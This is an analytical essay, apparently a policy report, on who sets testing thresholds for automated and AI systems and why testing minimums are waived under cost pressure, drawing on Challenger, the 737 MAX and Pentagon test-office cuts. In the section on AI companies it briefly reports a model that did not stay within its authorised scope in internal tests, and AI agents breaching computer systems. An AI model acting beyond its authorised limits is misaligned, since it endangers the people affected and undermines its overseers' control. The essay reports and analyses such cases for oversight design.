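The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) connects coverage and doubt more closely than the road rules do. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers learned systems that assist a person or work with one, but not more advanced automation. The applicant defines an ODD for the learned component itself, shows that the data represent it, and monitors in operation whether inputs stay within it. An input outside the tested domain becomes a reason for doubt. The paper sets no general figure for coverage or doubt. Because it is guidance, an applicant can propose another way of complying with aviation law without needing a waiver.

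The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many learned medical devices before sale. Its guidance, also non-binding, includes a promising way to handle software updates, which make old evidence less reliable. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a developer states in advance what it may change in a model, how it will test each change and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release updates that stay within it without a new application. The developer still proposes the pass mark, but must do so before seeing the results. In a public health emergency, the FDA can authorise a device on weaker evidence than usual, and it publishes a notice when it does.

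The EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of "high-risk" systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Providers choose the metrics and thresholds, although technical standards may narrow the choice. On doubt protocols, the Act requires that human overseers be able to intervene or stop the system safely, and it lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

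These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own legislation. A national authority may allow a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, but the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states.

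### Doubt about who is a civilian

Under a much older rule in the law of armed conflict, Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), attackers must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. Article 57 also requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. In the terms used for learned systems, Article 50 sets the fallback response (do not attack) but not how much doubt triggers it.

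States disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 its military's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

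A model can be accurate in tests and still leave doubt in a particular case. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians, and that ten of the 1,000 people in an area are fighters. It would flag nine or ten fighters and about 50 civilians, so only about 16% of the people it flags would be fighters. A commander told that the system is "95% accurate" might feel little doubt about someone who is probably a civilian. Developers would have to test such a system with a realistic share of civilians and report how often the people it flags are fighters.

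The 2023 edition of US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This is a demanding form of scenario coverage, because the enemy looks for scenarios the testers missed. The directive also requires a doubt protocol, under which a weapon must end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. It sets no numerical threshold for either requirement.

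Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The reviewers check, among other things, the test plans or results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. Testing is still required after a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check whether it was good enough. When time is short, this may have much the same effect as waiving the testing itself.

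### Whether an open standard is still a minimum

Most of these rules leave the developer to propose the measure of coverage, the target or both. Supporters consider this flexibility necessary because a delivery robot and a motorway truck meet different hazards, and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supports the draft GTR's preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements (AAMVA (2026)). Research also supports this view, since nobody has found a coverage value that reliably predicts safety, and the neuron coverage experiments suggest that a poor measure can make testing worse once it becomes a target.

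Critics can object that a minimum is weak if the developer defines it. The developer draws the boundary of the ODD, divides it into scenario types, chooses what to count and proposes how much is enough. Each choice may be defensible, but together they can make almost any set of tests count as adequate coverage. The benchmark of a competent human driver doesn't prevent this unless someone specifies how that driver performs, because a small difference in the assumed reaction time can decide whether a slow automated car passes. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

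The argument for flexibility is strong for the choice of measure, because regulators don't know which one to impose. It is much weaker for letting developers set the target after seeing their results or keep it secret. The FDA's change plans show that a regulator can require a commitment in advance without prescribing the method. A regulator could also add a few scenarios of its own to every developer's list without claiming that they are complete.

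The table shows who controls each part of the current rules.

| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Who may waive | Is a waiver published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer, within a human-driver benchmark | Authority that grants the approval | An approval authority provisionally, then a committee of members | Other members receive notice |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer, with an indicative EU target | Approval authority or its technical service | Member state, if the Commission agrees | Yes |
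| UL 4600 | Developer | Independent assessor | Developer, for items that are not compulsory | No requirement |
| US vehicle standards | NHTSA for equipment; nobody yet for driving | Manufacturer, with NHTSA investigating afterwards | NHTSA | Yes for commercial use; by letter to the applicant for research |
| EASA guidance | Applicant, with EASA's agreement | EASA | No waiver needed, since other means of compliance are possible | Not applicable |
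| FDA device review | Developer proposes, FDA accepts | FDA | FDA, in an emergency | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Provider | Provider or an outside body, depending on the system | National authority, temporarily | Commission and member states receive notice |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 50 | No numerical threshold | Commander, and possibly a court afterwards | Nobody | Not applicable |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Military, with no fixed number | Testers and senior officials | Deputy Secretary of Defense, for the senior review | No requirement in the directive |

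## Why testing minimums are waived under budget pressure and what could prevent it

Developers who help set their own thresholds also bear the cost when a test takes longer than planned or the system fails it. When money or time runs short, they have a reason, sometimes a strong one, to want the threshold lowered or the test skipped.

### Why skipping a test can pay

Suppose an automated car is ready for sale, and 60 more days of tests would cost the developer $120 million in test bills and postponed sales. The tests have a 5% chance of revealing a defect. Selling the car with that defect would cost the developer $500 million, and society as a whole, including the developer, $4 billion.

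By skipping the tests, the developer accepts an expected loss of 5% of $500 million, or $25 million, to save $120 million. Society's expected loss is 5% of $4 billion, or $200 million, which is $80 million more than the tests cost. The result depends on the chance of a defect:

| Chance that the tests reveal the defect | Developer's expected loss without tests | Society's expected loss without tests | Who gains from testing |
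|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 million | $80 million | Nobody |
| 5% | $25 million | $200 million | Society |
| 15% | $75 million | $600 million | Society |
| 30% | $150 million | $1.2 billion | Both |

A requirement matters between 3% and 24%, where even a careful, well-informed developer does better by skipping the tests. Above 24%, the developer would pay for them without being told to, and below 3% they aren't worth their cost to anyone.

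In practice nobody knows whether the chance is 5% or 2%, because rare failures are hard to measure. A manager who believes 2% can argue in good faith that the tests are a waste even for society. If the manager's bonus depends on the launch date, 2% may also start to look more reasonable.

Tests of the complete system come last, so earlier delays reduce the time left for them. In a 24-month project with the last four months reserved for testing, a 10% overrun in the first 20 months uses up half of the test period. By then the developer has spent most of the budget and may have promised customers a release date.

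Experience doesn't correct the mistake either. If ten managers each skip tests like these, there is a 60% chance that none of them ever sees the defect. Managers who insist on the tests will usually spend $120 million and find nothing. Even when the tests find something, colleagues see the delay and the repair bill, but no accounts show the accident the tests prevented.

### Six waivers before Challenger

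O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. In December 1982, NASA classed these seals as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, engineers found damage showing that the main seal in one joint had failed, and NASA placed a constraint on further launches. According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Lawrence Mulloy, a manager at NASA's Marshall centre, both imposed this constraint and waived it for six flights in a row. A handwritten note in the problem log that the commission examined reads "constraint can be lifted by project manager". On the next flight, in January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven people aboard died.

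Mulloy testified that everyone at NASA knew about the seals. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and that the problem never appeared in the paperwork for the final readiness reviews.

The seals were also outside their tested conditions. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C), and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). One of them later said they were "way below our data base". In learned-system terms, the engineers had detected that the shuttle was leaving its ODD, and the right fallback was to wait. Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, and a NASA manager decided not to pass the concern up. NASA had called off the launch the day before because of crosswinds, so its managers were willing to delay for a hazard they recognised.

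The best-known explanation is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a book discussed in the consultancy Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Each time a shuttle came back with damaged seals, engineers and managers revised how much damage they considered acceptable. On her account, they mostly followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly trade lives for the schedule. The commission's evidence partly supports her, since the managers closest to the boosters seem to have believed that the seals had ample margin.

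If Vaughan is right, higher penalties for accidents would not have been enough, because people who see no danger don't expect a penalty. The managers needed to interpret their own record better. With 95% confidence, six flights without a loss rule out only failure rates above 39%, and even the shuttle's 24 flights before the accident rule out only rates above 12%.

### Cost and schedule at Boeing

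Faulty readings from a single sensor on each aircraft led to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a flight control function called MCAS used its readings to determine when to push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS was conventional software, but its developers faced pressures that would be familiar to people who build learned systems.

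Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). To save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the avionics regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. After the first flight, the company gave the chief project engineer stock options for keeping to the schedule.

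It isn't clear that the missing 2,000 hours would have revealed the fault in MCAS. A test that Boeing did run is better evidence. In 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The law didn't require Boeing to report this result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the committee found no evidence that any of the four employees who knew of it and were authorised to act for the FAA had reported it. Ignoring a failed test can have the same effect as waiving the test, but leaves no waiver on record.

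Boeing also avoided scrutiny through its choice of words. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training, so employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. A developer of an automated car can similarly file a new hazard under a scenario type it has already tested.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, so a disagreement between them could have served as a sign of doubt. But MCAS used only one at a time, and the alert meant to warn pilots of a disagreement didn't work on most of the fleet.

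Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is often accusatory. The minutes and test results it quotes are stronger evidence than its judgements about motive. The report also acknowledges that Boeing and the FAA considered the certification compliant and that some of the omissions broke no rules. This makes the case more troubling for anyone who relies on minimum requirements, because the people involved could meet them and still leave the danger in place.

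### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

US law bars weapon systems from full production without the approval of the Pentagon's operational test office, according to CBS News. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff, estimating that the changes would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that civilian positions fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 positions, based on figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025.

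Some of those programmes had ended or merged with others, so not all of the reduction reflects abandoned tests. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also feared that the armed services could avoid some tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route.

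These warnings come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not report that a defective weapon had reached troops because of the cuts. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the office continued its mission. It is probably too early to tell whether the cuts let a defective weapon through, since one that skipped a test in 2025 may not fail until it sees combat. The watchdog group POGO reports in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that operational testing of the Army's new rifle came off the oversight list.

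After the cuts, weapons still needed approval, but the Pentagon's test office had far fewer people to check whether they deserved it. A legislature that looked only for formal waivers would have missed the change. *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that two Democrats in Congress warned that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk. The claimed saving is 0.4% of that amount.

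### Two AI companies under competitive pressure

Competition raises the cost of a delay. If falling 60 days behind a rival were to cost the car developer $600 million instead of $120 million, running the tests would lose money even if they were certain to find the $500 million defect.

Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, gave competition as a reason for weakening its own minimum. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases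 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive defended the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) also gave a technical reason, which is harder to dismiss. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company said it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

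Anthropic changed its policy openly and before the old promise forced it to stop. It also committed to publishing a risk report on its models every three to six months. This is better than quietly making an exception. But the promise was most valuable in the situation Anthropic now describes, when stopping is expensive and rivals continue. Nobody outside the company could hold it to that promise. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

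OpenAI's decisions that summer point the other way. In August, it paused some work on a model called Astra after tests revealed increasingly sophisticated behaviour in frontier AI systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI released Astra in September after more safety testing, and limited its most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Later that month, it shelved the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

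So a company in a race can still give up a release because of a failed test. But one such decision doesn't show that it would do so again, and OpenAI designed the tests, judged the results and could have overruled them. Its agents had breached computer systems that summer, which must have made the harm from another failure easier to imagine. A minimum should hold even when no recent incident has frightened the developer.

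### Making approval depend on the result

If the car developer can't sell the car until it passes the 60 days of tests, skipping them to save $120 million would mean giving up all sales. Such a rule prevents the developer from waiving the tests, while most other remedies only make waiving them more expensive.

The rule works only if an assessor can do the work and the developer can't choose an easier route. The Pentagon's test office has legal approval authority, but its staff now doubt they can use it properly. The middle tier of acquisition might become the easier route.

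Earlier tests would help because rejecting a system is easier before anyone has spent much money on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposes that military AI systems demonstrate robustness and meet other standards before the government awards a contract. It argues that people acquire an interest in continuing a purchase once it is under way. That argument fits the pattern of late testing, but the proposal isn't evidence that early certification works. Early certification also can't replace a test of the finished system, which doesn't exist when the government awards the contract. GAO has made the more modest recommendation that testers help plan a weapons programme from the start.

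The cheapest way to get around a required pass is to change what the system must pass. Suppose a car has passed the tests for 80 of its 100 scenario types, and the other 20 all involve heavy rain. The developer can remove heavy rain from the ODD and report 80 out of 80. Or it can keep heavy rain in the ODD and merge the 20 types with their dry-weather equivalents, which exploits the denominator problem in coverage scores. Both methods raise coverage from 80% to 100% without any new tests.

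A developer may narrow the ODD honestly, and an assessor can check by counting how often the cars in service drove in heavy rain anyway. The merged list is harder to defend, because the developer still intends the cars to drive in rain it hasn't tested. The obvious protection is to set the ODD and the list of types before the tests begin. Developers could still change them, but would have to report the result under both versions, for example 80 out of 100 under the original and 80 out of 80 under the revision.

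### Protecting the test budget and the tester

A ring-fenced budget, which managers may spend only on tests, might have prevented Boeing's 2,000-hour cut. But it may not help much if the people who should spend it have gone. The Pentagon's test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of the faster purchasing route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A year later, the office lost most of its civilian staff.

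Managers can get around a protected test budget without cutting it by charging ordinary debugging to it. They also gain by stopping tests early if unspent test money goes back to the project. Reserving time would probably work better than reserving money alone. If the rules guarantee 60 days of testing from the day the complete system is ready, a late design delays the launch instead of shortening the tests.

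Testers also need the protection of an independent technical authority, a person or office that can refuse a waiver and doesn't answer to the people responsible for the schedule. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia recommended that NASA create such an authority and give it control over all waivers of technical requirements. The need was already clear from Challenger, where the same manager imposed the constraint and lifted it.

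Boeing's case shows the danger of making compliance checks only partly independent. The FAA authorised some Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf, but Boeing still paid them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. Moving the decision to a public body isn't enough by itself, because the committee also describes FAA managers overruling their own team on a lightning protection feature of another Boeing aircraft.

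An office's power to refuse also does little if someone else controls its budget. GAO asks Congress to consider whether the Pentagon's test office has enough authority to determine its own staffing needs. A legislature could set a minimum number of assessors per programme and require anyone who overrules an assessor to give written reasons. The evidence for a technical authority is better than for a ring-fenced budget, but it comes mostly from accidents where the authority was missing or weak. It is therefore less useful for judging how often a strong authority prevents accidents.

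### Publishing waivers and signing for them

The commission thought it highly unlikely that the responsible officials would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. That judgement is about something that didn't happen, but it is the most direct support for making waivers visible.

Challenger also shows the limits of an expiry date. Each of the six waivers covered one flight, so they all expired within weeks or months, and Mulloy issued another one each time. An expiry date only helps if renewing a waiver is harder than getting the first one. For example, a second waiver could require new test evidence and a decision by someone outside the project. Developers could still avoid this rule by calling a waiver an interpretation or another way of complying. The public register would therefore have to include any decision made after testing began that turned a fail into a pass,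 whatever the developers called it.

Personal sign-off requires a named person to confirm that the system is ready, on the theory that people take more care when they can't blame a committee. NASA already had this system. A Thiokol manager signed the certificate for Challenger's boosters on 9 January 1986, and he and Mulloy signed the endorsement six days later, but neither document mentioned the O-rings.

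A signature can confirm only what is on the form. The signature would be more useful if the signer had to list every unmet requirement, every waiver still in force and every objection from engineers. An omission would then be a false statement by an identifiable person. Companies could still arrange for a busy or poorly informed manager to sign, so the technical authority should check the list first.

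### Sending the developer the bill

Liability is meant to close the gap between the developer's loss and society's. At a 5% chance of a defect, the tests in the example are worth their cost to the developer only if it expects to pay at least $2.4 billion of the $4 billion. But a company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $50 million and it still skips the tests. Large companies can create the same limit by putting the cars in a small subsidiary.

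Compulsory insurance could solve that problem, and it would also replace an uncertain future loss with a premium due before launch. An insurer covering the full $4 billion would have to charge about $200 million more for the untested car, so the developer would save $80 million by paying for the tests.

This assumes that the insurer can estimate the chance of a defect. If it believes the chance is 2%, it adds only $80 million to the premium, and skipping the tests saves money again. Insurers are good at pricing frequent events, but a new automated fleet has a short record, and one software fault can affect all its cars at once. Insurers may respond by capping the cover, which brings back the original gap.

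The 737 MAX is a reason not to rely on financial deterrence alone. Regulators grounded the aircraft for at least 18 months, so Boeing bore a large part of the cost of its mistake. The prospect of such a loss had not stopped Boeing from cutting tests, perhaps because nobody there thought the loss was likely. For weapons, liability is an even weaker deterrent, since the people harmed can rarely sue.

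### The case against absolute minimums

Delaying deployment can also kill people. *The Enemy of Good* (Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, RAND, 2017) compared introducing automated cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting saved no lives under any conditions it explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Human drivers keep killing people while the developer improves the car, and the car may need experience on the road to improve.

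The effect of a delay depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose the cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers. At the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a 60-day delay would lead to about 0.7 additional deaths for a fleet of 10,000 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year, and about 430 for a fleet that drives a tenth of all US miles. Supporters of early release can argue that the larger number is the relevant one, because delaying the first small fleet may also delay later deployments.

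Developers can also game fixed tests. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce emissions only during them. Tuning a learned system to a known list of scenarios can also make it perform better in testing than in use, even without fraud, and it takes time away from the search for unlisted hazards. Anthropic's experience also suggests that a threshold set years in advance may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a developer who must meet it anyway will spend money for little gain in safety.

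Some situations leave no time for the normal procedure, and in a war or an epidemic, an imperfect system may be much better than none. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, but it exempts time-critical defensive systems. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so without the exemption, the rule could prevent a ship from defending itself.

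The argument from delay is the strongest of these, but it supports setting a low safety bar more than it supports skipping the tests that show a car meets it. Kalra and Groves compared cars whose safety was known, but in practice somebody has to establish that a car is 10% safer. If the 60 days of tests would reveal a fault that makes the car more dangerous than a human driver, releasing it early also leads to deaths. The danger of gaming is a reason to vary the tests and keep some secret, which a minimum requirement can allow. Emergencies do need exceptions, and a rule without them would probably be abandoned in the first emergency.

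### An exception that saves no money

A regulator can make waivers available in emergencies without making them an attractive way to save money. Suppose $40 million of the $120 million is the cost of testing and $80 million is postponed sales. The regulator could grant a 60-day waiver only if the developer still runs the tests, publishes the missing evidence and puts no more than a tenth of the planned fleet on the road.

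The developer then saves nothing on tests and recovers about $8 million of the postponed sales. If the harm is proportional to the number of cars, society's expected loss falls from $200 million to at most $20 million. A company that only wanted to save money would have little reason to apply, but a hospital with no radiologist might apply because even a few working systems would be valuable to it. OpenAI's release of Astra was a similar limited release, with the most dangerous capabilities reserved for a few testers, although OpenAI set its own conditions.

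Waivers are harder to make public for weapons, since a published list of untested features would help an enemy. A committee of legislators could receive the list in confidence instead. Financial penalties are also a weak deterrent for a government department, because taxpayers would pay them. Officials would have a stronger reason to request few waivers if they had to explain each one to that committee in person.

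The rule would need to be strictest about renewals, because renewing an exception makes it normal. The first waiver of the O-ring constraint, in July 1985, might have been defensible while engineers investigated the damage. If the second waiver had required new evidence and the signature of someone above Mulloy, NASA's senior managers would have learned about the seal damage five flights before Challenger's last.
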